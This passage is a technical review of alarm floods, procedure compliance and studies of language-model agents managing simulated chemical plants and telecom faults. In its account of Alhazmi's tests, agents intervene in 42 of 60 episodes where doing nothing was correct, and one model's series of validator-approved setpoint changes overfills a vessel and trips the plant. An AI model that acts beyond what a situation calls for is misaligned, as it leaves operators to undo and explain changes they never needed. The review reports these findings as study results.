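Supporters of strict compliance argue that operators should follow a procedure even when they think it does not fit, because engineers have time to analyse and test procedures, while a crew in an emergency has incomplete information and little time. People under pressure also tend to hold on to their first explanation. When everyone follows the same text, colleagues can predict and check one another's actions.

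Three Mile Island supports this view, since the crew cut back emergency pumps that had started correctly. So does the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. During a start-up, operators kept a distillation column's outlet closed for hours, contrary to the written procedure, and overfilled the column. However, investigators also found that the refinery's procedures were out of date and that operators had departed from them in earlier start-ups too, so ordering operators to follow them would not have fully solved the problem.

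Roth and colleagues recorded a similar error of judgement at the second plant. Crews there restored water to the steam generators by an unusual route and then returned to the general procedure for a reactor trip. One step required them to start emergency injection, which pumps water into the reactor loop, if the pressuriser pressure was below 1,830 psi. All seven crews that reached this step skipped it because they thought their own cooling had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking and the plant needed the injection. One of these two crews started it later, when the plant reached a different written limit. In the other crew, everyone except the supervisor knew the scenario in advance, and he had not found the leak when the exercise ended.

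Another step in the same procedure required crews to close the valves through which they had just restored the water, which would have cut the supply off again. All eight crews that worked through the procedure left the valves open. The guidance behind the procedures acknowledged that operators would need some judgement here. A ninth crew followed a separate rule on low pressuriser level and started emergency injection although there was no leak.

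The first plant provided an example of crews being too cautious about acting without instructions. Its procedure had crews block the automatic start of emergency injection, and noted that they might need to start it by hand if conditions degraded. As the reactor loop lost water, six of the eight crews discussed starting injection, and five decided against it. Afterwards, six of the eight crews said they could not have acted until they met an explicit limit, such as a reactor vessel level below 40 per cent. Waiting was not clearly wrong, because injection might have delayed the return of water to the steam generators, but few crews showed any sign of weighing one risk against the other.

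The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people, is another example. Many of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block, as the emergency plan required, and waited for an evacuation that never came. Many survivors had left on their own initiative. This was an evacuation plan rather than an operating procedure, but it had the same weakness: it relied on helicopters and the people in charge still being able to carry out the evacuation.

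Supporters of compliance can reply that a procedure has to give a safe response, not necessarily the best one. Roth and colleagues accept that crews following the text by rote would eventually have prevented severe core damage in their scenarios, though only after conditions had become much worse. They favour leaving room for judgement, but say their results alone do not settle the matter. Judgement also needs practice, which automation can take away, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983.

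Neither compliance nor judgement was enough on its own at the low-pressure step. Compliance would have been wrong for five crews, and judgement was wrong for the other two. The outcome depended on whether the crew could tell a leak from the effects of its own cooling. Asking a colleague did not always help, since both crews that wrongly skipped the step had their shift supervisors' agreement.

It seems reasonable to set a higher standard for skipping a protective step than for taking a precaution early. On the column, cutting the steam sooner than the procedure requires usually loses some production, while skipping the drum-level check may destroy pump B. This is only a rule of thumb, because the early precaution in the reactor exercise carried its own risk.

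### What carries over to an agent

Any agent that works from the same procedures will meet the same gaps, even if the text is encoded as a finite-state machine. Software that enforced the two looping procedures would stop and start the pumps until someone intervened, and a gate based on the reversed radiation check would force the agent into the wrong procedure. A program can easily detect a loop by counting its visits to each state, but choosing a safe way out requires understanding what the steps are for.

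Some human limits matter much less for software. It does not get tired, can search a site's procedures in seconds and can record every alarm, so it need not lose track of one as six crews did. Roth and colleagues describe an earlier comparison between crews and an AI program called Cognitive Environment Simulation on the hidden-leak emergency. The program detected disturbances sooner and followed their implications more thoroughly. But the comparison used only one crew for each version of the event, and each crew consisted of two training instructors. Much of what the crews did was follow the procedures, which did not constrain the program's diagnosis in the same way.

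Noticing a missing symptom may be harder for an agent. If its software calls the model only when something changes, the model may never check a humidity reading that has stayed normal. The agent would have to work out which readings its explanation implies and check them, even if they have raised no alarm.

Crews also benefited from having several people. At the first plant, three crews replaced an implausible explanation of the hidden leak with a better one, and each time the new idea came from a different person. Several copies of the same model, given the same information, may all make the same mistake. Dividing the work may carry over better to AI agents. When one part of a crew looked for the leak while the rest continued with the procedure, the crew began the cooldown procedure after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two tasks. But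 the crews chose how to work, so more capable crews may have been more likely to divide the tasks. Dividing them also required coordination. In one crew, the people looking for the leak had shut off a cooling loop that the others needed for their next step, and they resolved the conflict only because they were talking to each other.

An agent may also lack knowledge that the procedure's writers took for granted. At one step in the leak procedure, crews had to check whether steam generator pressure was "stable or increasing" and return to step 1 if it was not. The check was meant to detect a break in the steam system. Twelve crews reached it with the pressure falling because they were cooling the plant, and nine of them treated the pressure as stable and went on, as they had been trained to do. An agent with only the text would probably have gone back to step 1.

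## What an alarm flood does to an operator and to an agent

In the hidden-leak exercise, six crews missed the alarm that pointed to the fault because it arrived among many others. Process operators face the same problem on a larger scale during an alarm flood. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, gives the usual industry measure. A flood begins when more than ten alarms reach one operator in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

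In steady operation, the target is about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, act and see the reading recover. Even the busiest ten minutes should have no more than ten alarms. The system should be in flood less than 1 per cent of the time, which is a limit of about seven hours a month.

Many plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from a professional body, compares recommended rates with recorded ones:

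| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Peak per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The recorded figures came from Matrikon, a supplier of alarm-management software, and are at least 15 years old, so well-run plants may do better now.

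Alarms in the power industry arrive at a peak rate of one every 1.7 seconds. According to the Energy Institute, ten a minute, or one every six seconds, is enough to make operators abandon the alarm list in an emergency and look for the problem some other way. Operators may also learn to ignore alarms on ordinary days. They did this routinely at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions in 1998 killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

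### How one pump trip becomes eleven alarms

A single fault can start a flood because its effects spread through the plant and each one crosses a limit of its own. If pump A trips on the distillation column and nobody responds, the alarms might arrive like this (the times are illustrative):

| Time after the trip | Alarm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Pump A stopped | The motor has lost power |
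| 1 second | Pump A discharge pressure low | The pump has stopped pushing liquid |
| 3 seconds | Reflux flow low | No liquid returns to the column |
| 3 seconds | Product flow low | The same pump delivers the product |
| 20 seconds | Reflux valve fully open | The flow loop is trying to restore the flow |
| 1 minute | Feed to next unit low | That unit runs on the column's product |
| 90 seconds | Top temperature high | No reflux cools the top trays |
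| 3 minutes | Drum level high | Vapour is still condensing |
| 4 minutes | Drum level very high | The drum is nearly full |
| 5 minutes | Top temperature very high | Heavy material has reached the top |
| 5½ minutes | Column pressure high | Liquid covers part of the condenser |

All eleven alarms are accurate, but only the first identifies the cause. With the eleventh, the alarms count as a flood by the industry measure. By then the drum is full, and the roughly five minutes the operator had to start pump B have passed.

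A real list would probably be longer and less orderly. If the pressure hovers around its limit, its alarm may sound and clear repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. The next unit will raise its own alarms as its feed runs out. Alarms may also appear in a misleading order. If the control system checks the reflux flow every second but the motor status less often, "reflux flow low" may appear before "pump A stopped".

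### The explosion at Milford Haven

The best-known alarm flood preceded an explosion at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the explosion. *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, uses HSE's report to analyse the alarm failures.

Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. The operators had to call the fire brigade and shut that unit down while still running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The disturbance interrupted the flow to the cracker's deethaniser column and then to its debutaniser column. As the liquid levels in the columns fell, their outlet valves closed automatically to keep some liquid inside. The operators restored the flow, but the debutaniser's outlet valve stayed shut, although the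 control system showed it as open.

The debutaniser filled with liquid and vented through a relief valve towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The knock-out drum, a vessel that catches liquid before it reaches the flare, overfilled. A pipe leading out of the drum broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

In the last 11 minutes, the operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. They did not respond to the high-level alarm on the knock-out drum, which exida attributes to the flood of alarms. They also had no display showing the whole process. Such a display could have revealed the shut valve by showing that liquid was entering the debutaniser but not reaching the next column. The operators also had too little training for abnormal situations.

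Fewer alarms might not have been enough to prevent the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the investigation, also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the accident made the regulator, HSE, more critical of alarm systems and prompted new guidance. A free information sheet followed in May 2000, advising companies to compare their alarm rates with good practice, talk to operators, fix what they found and check the results (Process Engineering, *HSE sounds the alarm*, 2000). HSE's current principles, in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, require every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. IChemE's *Milford Haven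 incident summary 24 Jul 94* adds that when the level in a knock-out drum is very high, liquid should be removed fast enough to prevent an overflow.

### How engineers reduce the number of alarms

The basic remedy is rationalisation, in which a team of engineers and operators reviews each alarm and records its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the response and the time available. They remove alarms that need no response, correct badly chosen limits and assign priorities. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests making about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. In the plants that the Energy Institute described, 25 per cent were low, 40 per cent medium and 35 per cent high, so operators could tell little about an alarm's urgency from its high priority.

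A full review takes a lot of work, so existing plants often start with the few alarms that sound most often. At one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85 per cent of the alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent. The average alarm rate fell by 26 per cent, and the number of alarms that were permanently on fell from 30 to eight. Engineers can estimate such gains in advance by applying the proposed changes to last month's alarm records.

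On the column, a review would probably remove "reflux valve fully open" and "pump A discharge pressure low", because the operator would respond to them the same way as to the pump alarm. One fault would still set off nine alarms. In a study cited by exida, Reising and Montgomery concluded that handling floods requires more sophisticated methods, such as suppressing alarms automatically.

Suppression by operating state hides alarms that are expected from a condition the operator already knows about. When pump A's status is "stopped", the system could hide the low-flow alarms for the reflux, the product and the next unit's feed, which would cut the list to six. It must restore the reflux alarm once pump B starts, because a low flow would then mean pump B is not delivering. The method also depends on a correct status signal. If the signal reads "stopped" while the pump is running with a blocked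 suction line, the system hides the alarm that would have revealed the blockage.

First-alarm logic, also called first-out, records which alarm in a related group came first. It is common on large machines with many trip conditions. When a compressor trips on low oil pressure, its speed and discharge pressure fall too, and those alarms may fill the screen within a second. The logic keeps "oil pressure low" marked as first. It works well when all the signals go through one fast controller. Across a whole plant, differences between clocks can reverse the order, and the first alarm may come from an instrument that just responds quickly.

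Software can compare an alarm flood with past ones by storing the alarm sequences from earlier disturbances and finding the one most like the current sequence. Researchers have adapted DNA-comparison algorithms for this task because they allow for missing alarms, extra alarms and small changes of order. If the current flood resembles one from a pump trip last year, the operator can see what caused that one and how the crew dealt with it. The method helps little when the fault is new or the plant has changed since the earlier flood.

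A causal graph can cover combinations of alarms that have never occurred. It represents equipment or alarms as points, with arrows from causes to effects. Software traces the arrows back from the active alarms to a fault that would explain them all. On the column, a stopped pump explains all eleven alarms. A reflux meter that wrongly reads zero would also raise "reflux flow low" and make the loop open the valve. But with the pump running, the open valve would increase the real reflux, so the drum level and the top temperature would fall instead of rising. If the arrows record the direction of each change, the software can distinguish these two faults.

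Engineers can draw such a graph from piping diagrams, which is slow, or software can learn one from alarm records. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LMT*, learned the graph from records by combining a language model with timestamps. The language model read the text of each alarm, without the times, and scored from 0 to 1 how much it sounded like a cause and, separately, how much it sounded like an effect. The researchers used these scores to train a smaller model, which estimated from the wording alone how plausible each arrow was. A statistical model of event rates then adjusted the estimates using the timestamps. For example, an arrow from pump trips to high pressure gains support if high-pressure alarms are more frequent after pump trips than at other times.

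Xiao and colleagues added the second stage because a language model can mistake a familiar sequence of words for a cause. They report good results in simulations, especially when there were few alarm records to learn from. However, their graph cannot contain loops, and in many plants recycled material or heat can carry a disturbance back to where it began.

### What an agent would still have to cope with

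Reading speed would be a much smaller problem for an agent. Language models process text as word fragments called tokens. If each alarm record takes about 30 tokens, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would come to about 8,000 tokens, a small part of what current models accept in one prompt. The 8,500 alarms at Longford would come to about 255,000, before the software added any procedures, drawings or readings. The software might then have to shorten the list, and could drop the one alarm that mattered.

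How often the software can call the model is a tighter limit. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment on a physical heater, a decision took 34 seconds on average. At the Milford Haven rate, about 14 new alarms would arrive in that time. An agent that handled the 275 alarms one at a time would need more than two and a half hours. The software therefore has to pass alarms on in groups, but it may put alarms from two separate faults into one group or split the alarms from one fault between two groups.

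An agent that reads faster than the crew still gets the same faulty information. At Milford Haven, it would have seen the debutaniser's outlet valve wrongly shown as open. To doubt this, it would have had to compare the flows in and out of the column, which it could do only if its software supplied both readings or let it request them.

Some of the worst accidents involved alarms that failed to sound. At Texas City in 2005, the column's backup high-level alarm did not sound while the main level instrument showed the level falling. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England the same year, a tank gauge failed and its high-level alarm did not sound. An independent switch that should have raised another alarm and stopped the flow into the tank also failed. The tank overflowed, and the resulting fire caused losses of about £1 billion. An agent that only responded to alarms would have had no reason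 to check the Buncefield tank.

### A test on simulated telecom alarms

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, tested how well a language model traces many alarms to their source. The paper concerns telecom networks, and its main results come from simulated data. But telecom operators have a similar task to plant operators, because one failed device can raise alarms on many others, and the simulation included several of the data faults found in plant alarm systems.

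The researchers started with a map of a real network, GÉANT, which links European research institutions. They added simulated equipment to each site and injected seven types of fault, including failed cards, cut cables and sites that lost power. A program worked out which devices each fault would affect and generated their alarms. It then deleted some alarms, repeated others, set each device's clock slightly wrong and mixed in unrelated alarms, which made up nearly half the total in one version of the data. Each method received the alarms from one incident and the layout of the network, and had to rank the devices most likely to be at fault.

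The language model was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. In one version it received everything in a single prompt. In another it could also ask for more information, such as recent changes to a device or the other devices at the same site. These were the results over 200 incidents:

| Method | Correct first choice (per cent) | Correct in first three (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Device with the earliest critical alarm | 65.0 | 65.0 |
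| Language model with queries | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| Language model, single prompt | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Search of the network layout using alarm times | 57.5 | 79.0 |
| Causal graph learned from alarm times | 51.5 | 65.5 |
| Device with the most alarms | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| Random choice among devices with alarms | 28.5 | 54.5 |

The first row is a one-line rule, similar to first-alarm logic applied after removing alarms below critical priority. It beat the single-prompt model by ten incidents out of 200, or five percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the researchers did not compare the methods incident by incident, so the rule may not be better. They also ran each version of the model only once, and its answers can vary from run to run. Still, the model showed no advantage over a rule that needs almost no computation.

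Much of the rule's success comes from the severity labels. Choosing the earliest alarm of any severity was correct in only 42.5 per cent of incidents. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that their simulation marks the faulty device's alarm as critical too reliably. The rule would probably do worse in a plant where a third of alarms have high priority, as in the Energy Institute's figures. On the column, it would find the fault if "pump A stopped" were critical, but if only the pressure alarm were critical, it would select that alarm instead.

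The researchers also tried the earliest-alarm rule on real telecom records, where it picked out a root cause in 77.3 per cent of 4,539 bursts. The records did not state the cause of each burst, so the researchers inferred it from a graph of which types of alarm cause which others. They warn that this favours a rule that looks for early alarms. The task was also easier in one way, because the rule had to identify a type of alarm, not a device.

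Both versions of the model failed on all 12 incidents in which a site lost power. The site's own equipment could not send an alarm, so every alarm came from working devices elsewhere. The one-line rule also got none right. Two other methods searched the network layout for a silent site; one found all 12 and the other found ten. The researchers designed those two methods and the simulation themselves, and ran them on their own company's software. They gave the single-prompt model a list of candidates but do not say whether it included silent devices, so that model's score of zero may be partly due to the set-up.

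Letting the model ask questions made little difference. In an earlier run of 40 incidents, it made 263 queries, but its first choice matched that of the single-prompt version in 38 incidents. Of these queries, 101 were for records of recent changes, although blaming the most recent change was one of the worst methods in the test. The researchers conclude that the alarm list already held the information needed to do better. This seems wrong for the power failures. The missing clue there was which devices had gone quiet, and the model could have asked for a list of the devices at a site.

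The column could have a similar gap if one electrical fault stopped pump A and cut off its status signal. The "Pump A stopped" alarm would never appear, and the first alarm would be for low flow or low pressure. An agent would have to work out from the drawings that the pump feeds both the reflux and product lines, and suspect the pump because both flows had stopped.

Lost alarms were also the main source of difficulty overall. Restoring them in the 40-incident version improved the one-line rule by 15 percentage points and the two layout searches by 15 and 20. Correcting the clocks made no difference to the rule but improved the searches by about ten points. The researchers did not repeat these trials with the language model, so its sensitivity to each kind of bad data is unknown.

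It is uncertain how much of this applies to a plant. Half of the simulated faults raised three alarms or fewer, and the largest raised 103, so most incidents were far smaller than a flood. A network device usually either has a working connection or does not, whereas plant disturbances spread over minutes through flow, heat and pressure, and control loops can hide them or move them elsewhere. But a plant agent could check continuous measurements between alarms, which the telecom model could not. On the column, if the drum level started to rise just as the reflux flow reading dropped to zero, the agent could tell within a minute that the flow meter was probably right.

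Tests on simulated plants come closer, but they involve few alarms. In a trial on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, alarms trigger the agent. Another simulator, OperAItor, has 22 alarms. If all 22 sounded at once, they would count as a flood by the industry measure, but they would be less than a tenth of the number the Milford Haven operators received in 11 minutes.

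## How agents diagnose faults and act outside normal operation

An alarm list shows where the effects of a fault have appeared, but the agent must work out the cause and decide what to do. Most designs do this in a cycle. Software summarises the state of the plant, and the language model diagnoses the problem and chooses an action from a limited set. If the action passes the checks, the control system carries it out. The software then takes new readings, and the cycle starts again.

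Suppose pump A on the distillation column stopped two minutes ago, when the reflux drum was half full. A useful summary would give the drum level (70 per cent), its trend (up ten points a minute) and the time until the drum is full (three minutes). The drum is filling and nothing is leaving it, so the agent might diagnose a stopped pump and start pump B. On the next cycle, it should see the reflux flow recover. If the flow stays at zero, the agent has to revise its diagnosis, perhaps to a blocked suction line, and cut the steam.

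An agent can diagnose a fault correctly but take the wrong action, or the other way round. An agent that misreads the fault might still prevent a trip by cutting the steam. A test that records only whether the plant kept running is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent understood the problem.

### A simulated plant and 13 scenarios

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports one of the most detailed closed-loop tests so far. Khalid Alhazmi of SABIC, a Saudi chemical company, put language models in charge of handling disturbances on the Tennessee Eastman process. This simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas, and a stripper that purifies the product. It has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other devices that a controller can adjust. It shuts down automatically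 if the reactor reaches a pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175°C, or if any of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

The plant ran under a published control scheme with two parts switched off: the composition trims, which correct the mixture of reactants, and the override loops, which cut production as the plant approaches a limit. Alhazmi called the reduced scheme the baseline and used the complete scheme as a reference for good performance. The agent could switch either part back on.

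In five of the 13 scenarios, the baseline could cope with the disturbance, and the right response was to do nothing. In another five, which were safety-critical, the reactor pressure rose until the baseline tripped. The other three required a change in product grade that the baseline could not deliver.

Four of the five safety-critical scenarios involved the same disturbance, an imbalance in the composition of the reactants. It occurred alone, in a milder form, at a higher production rate, and together with a second disturbance. The fifth was the loss of a feed at maximum production. Alhazmi ran every scenario with three patterns of random measurement noise, which gave 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours each. Alhazmi fixed the scenarios before testing any language model and developed the prompt on a separate set.

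### What the agent saw and could do

The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, with at least 15 minutes between calls and no more than 12 calls in an episode. An accepted action took effect after three simulated minutes, however long the model took to answer. These settings suit a disturbance that takes hours to cause a trip, but on the column, where the drum fills in about five minutes, they would allow an agent only one decision.

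The prompt combined a general operating procedure for any plant with a description of this one, which software generated from the control system's configuration. The procedure ranked safety first, followed by protecting equipment, keeping the plant running, product quality and profit. It also required the model to simulate actions before proposing them and to leave self-correcting disturbances alone. The model received no worked examples and no written responses to individual faults. The study therefore tests how a model handles a fault without instructions for that specific fault, and gives little evidence of how well it would follow a site's own procedures.

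At each call, the model received a summary of the last four hours. This listed the active alarms, the trends, any valves that had reached their limits and any instruments with conflicting readings. For each trip limit, it gave the remaining margin and the time until the plant would reach the limit at the present rate. It also included a forecast of what would happen if nobody changed anything. Ordinary software had therefore done much of an operator's interpretation before the model received the summary.

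The model replied with one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one of these actions:

- change one of nine setpoints within a fixed range
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops
- run one of four procedures checked in advance: cut production by 25 per cent, cut it by 50 per cent, lower the pressure by a step, or take the plant to its lowest stable rate
- do nothing
- order a controlled shutdown, which counted as a failure.

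The agent could not move a valve directly, but it could test an action on a simulation of the plant before replying. Much like a training simulator in a control room, the simulation started from an estimate of the plant's current state but had no information about the real disturbance.

A validator then checked the proposal. Its static checks confirmed that the action was on the list, that any new setpoint was within range and not too far from the old one, and that the agent was not changing the same setpoint again too soon or exceeding its limit on total actions. For setpoint changes and for switching on the trims or override loops, the validator also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected the action if it would cause a trip that doing nothing would not, make a trip happen more than six minutes earlier, or push a pressure or temperature margin further below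 a set minimum than doing nothing would. After a rejection, the model received the reasons and could revise its proposal once.

### Results on the 39 episodes

Alhazmi tested Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic with high and low limits on how much it could reason before answering, and two cheaper models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek:

| Controller | Within limits (of 39) | Correct diagnosis (of 39) | Actions per episode | Model cost per episode (US$) |
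|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | – | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 33 | 2.5 | 2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 32 | 2.8 | 1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 30 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 29 | 1.9 | 0.07 |

The baseline tripped in all 15 safety-critical episodes. In one, the reactant mixture drifted and the baseline tripped after about six hours. Sonnet 5 at high effort switched on the composition trims, cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours.

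The agent was also more cautious than the reference controller. Across the safety-critical episodes, peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa under the agent and 2,797 kPa under the reference controller, and the agent fed in about 19 per cent less reactant. This reduced production considerably for only a small gain in safety margin. Alhazmi suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the plant is safe.

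The differences between the four model configurations are too small to rank them. The 39 episodes cover only 13 situations, because the noise patterns changed only the measurements. Each configuration ran each episode once, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so repeating the test might produce a different number of trips. Even a perfect score on 39 episodes would not rule out a failure rate that no plant would accept.

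An agent can also keep a plant within limits while making the wrong product. In one scenario, operators wanted to lower the product grade from 54 to 40 per cent. Sonnet 5 did nothing in any of the three episodes. The plant never came near a trip, but the product settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. The summary showed the target and the measured value side by side, but not the difference between them.

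Alhazmi repeated the three product-grade scenarios with a summary that also gave the difference between the two numbers Sonnet 5 already had. Sonnet 5 then corrected the grade in all nine episodes, and the average error fell from 4.8 points to 0.3. This fix is easy when engineers know that a quantity is important, but in an unforeseen event they may not know which comparison to put in the summary.

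### Three trips and 42 unnecessary interventions

Three of the 156 episodes run by the models ended in a trip. Sonnet 5 at low effort caused one of them when the reactant mixture became unbalanced at a high production rate. It diagnosed a sticking valve, switched on the override loops and kept adjusting setpoints. None of this corrected the mixture, and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model recognised the imbalance, switched on the composition trims and cut production in stages to keep the vessels from overfilling while the trims took effect.

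Alhazmi presents this pair as a case in which more reasoning changed the outcome, but acknowledges that one pair is weak statistical evidence. Each version ran the episode only once, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips. In one, the composition of a feed was varying randomly, which the baseline could handle. The reactor pressure was normal and no limit was close. GLM-5.2 diagnosed several simultaneous faults, switched on both protective components, cut production and moved setpoints until the stripper ran empty after 16.5 hours. In the other, it correctly diagnosed a composition problem and switched on the trims, but later wrongly concluded that the plant had lost a feed. It changed setpoints in response, which overfilled the stripper.

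The validator had accepted every action that contributed to these trips. Each action looked safe when simulated alone for six hours without the real disturbance, but in both GLM-5.2 episodes the harm came from a series of actions. A crew would run a similar risk if it approved an agent's proposals one at a time and never reviewed their combined effect.

The agents intervened unnecessarily much more often than the plant tripped. The four configurations faced 60 episodes in which they should have done nothing, and they intervened in 42. Only one of these interventions led to a trip, so Alhazmi describes them as usually inconsequential, which is fair as far as trips are concerned. But in a real plant, minor disturbances are far more common than dangerous ones, and an agent that responded to 70 per cent of them would have many chances to repeat GLM-5.2's mistake. It would also lose production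 and leave the crew to explain the changes it made.

A test on a simulated distillation column found a similar weakness in steady operation. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for the column every five minutes, and model predictive control adjusted the flows to meet them. When the column had to reach a new target away from its usual operating conditions, the agent's accumulated error was less than half that of model predictive control alone. But when the column only had to stay on target during a disturbance, the agent's error was about ten times that of model predictive control alone. Rosenthal recommends leaving ordinary regulation to conventional control and using the agent only when the plant needs a new plan.

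The wording of the prompt also made a large difference in Rosenthal's tests. In one set of ten runs, the agent abandoned the purity specification six times. A one-line change to the prompt reduced this to zero.

### What happened without the validator

A plant may stay safe only because a validator rejects the agent's bad proposals until it makes a good one. To test this, Alhazmi reran Sonnet 5 at high effort without the simulation check, and then with no validator. The plant stayed within limits in all 39 episodes both times.

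In the original run, the validator's simulation check rejected nothing and its static checks rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. Without the validator, the software applied them as proposed and the plant still stayed within limits. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions came from the model.

This is reasonable for Sonnet 5 at high effort on these scenarios. However, the model still had to choose from the same short list of actions, and it could still try them in simulation first. The static checks rejected more proposals from the other configurations: 10 from Sonnet 5 at low effort, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2. Alhazmi did not run any of these without the validator, so nobody knows whether it prevented a trip. A validator may also be worth having if it stops one very bad proposal in a thousand, which a test of this size would probably not reveal.

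### A simple rule table did as well

The most important comparison for interpreting these results is between the language models and a program that applied a short table of rules. Alhazmi wrote the rules based on ordinary alarm response. The program cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protective components when alarms persisted, and adjusted the corresponding setpoint when a level alarm sounded. It had the same summary, actions and validator as the models, and Alhazmi did not tune it to individual scenarios. It kept the plant within limits as well as Sonnet 5 at high effort did.

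The test therefore gives no evidence that a plant needs a language model to stay within its limits. Every safety-critical episode could be solved by switching on components that engineers had already designed and Alhazmi had switched off. The agent had to choose when to use them, but a few fixed rules could do that too. Alhazmi acknowledges this and says that the study did not include abnormal situations with no existing component or procedure.

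These are the situations that would justify using an agent, such as the condenser leak on the column, which no procedure mentions. Alhazmi's results do not show what a language model would do in such a case. The scenarios also used only the simulator's built-in disturbances, with no added sensor or actuator faults, so they did not recreate the kind of false valve signal that misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

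The rule table named the cause correctly in only 2 of the 15 safety-critical episodes, whereas Sonnet 5 at high effort did so in all 15. Alhazmi regards this as the main demonstrated contribution of the model's reasoning. Maintenance staff can use a correct diagnosis to decide what to repair, even when it does not change the immediate response. Diagnosis matters more when different faults need different remedies, as a stopped pump and a failed flow meter do on the column.

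But the gap between 2 and 15 probably overstates the difference in ability. The rules responded to alarms and did not attempt a real diagnosis. An episode counted as correct if the model gave an accepted diagnosis at any call, even if it gave a different one later, and the models' final diagnoses were less accurate. And 12 of the 15 episodes involved the same kind of composition imbalance, so a model that recognised only this problem would score well.

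More accurate diagnosis was not associated with fewer trips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the fewest correct diagnoses of the four configurations but kept the plant within limits in every episode. The protective components seem to have tolerated enough error to work even when the agent was wrong about the cause.

### When the agent is told what has failed

*From Detection to Action*, by Vyas, Gill and colleagues, separates action from diagnosis more clearly. A conventional monitoring program identified the fault for the agent, which then had to find a way to keep the process running. One part of the agent chose a target operating state, and another chose the commands to reach it. The researchers then simulated the effect of the commands with the fault included, and conventional software accepted or rejected the result. After a rejection, the model received feedback and tried again, up to a fixed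 number of times.

They ran each fault ten times with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two small OpenAI models that are now old. The two simulated processes were the mixing module from the group's earlier work and a tank reactor with a cooling jacket. In the reactor, the agent could change the setpoints for temperature, level and feed flow.

| Process and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
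| Mixing: pump failed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: pump weakened | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: clogged pipe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: pump weakened | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

When the valve is stuck, the reactor gets too hot, and lowering the temperature setpoint does not help because the valve cannot open further. The agent has to reduce the feed so that the reaction produces less heat, and accept lower production. GPT-4.1-mini found suitable setpoints in every run, typically after about two rounds of feedback. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of its ten runs, each time on its first proposal. In the other six, feedback did not lead it to an acceptable answer.

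GPT-4o-mini made two kinds of mistake on the mixing module. When the main pump had weakened, it often chose the right operating state but switched on the weakened pump along with the equipment that state required. With the sensor fault, it often chose the bypass route when the normal one was still usable, then gave the correct commands for the bypass. Neither model left out a device that its chosen state required, so an audit for missed steps alone would have found no errors.

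A complete run took between 33 and 52 seconds on average, which would be fast enough for these processes but would take a good part of the time available on the column. The results are better evidence about choosing a response than Alhazmi's, because the agent had to set several values itself and could not just switch on a ready-made protection. But the researchers supplied the agent with the part of the task that crews in the hidden-leak exercise found hardest. Their validation also required a model of each fault, and they acknowledge that their digital twin cannot test a response to a truly new fault.

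### Language models and specialised diagnostic tools

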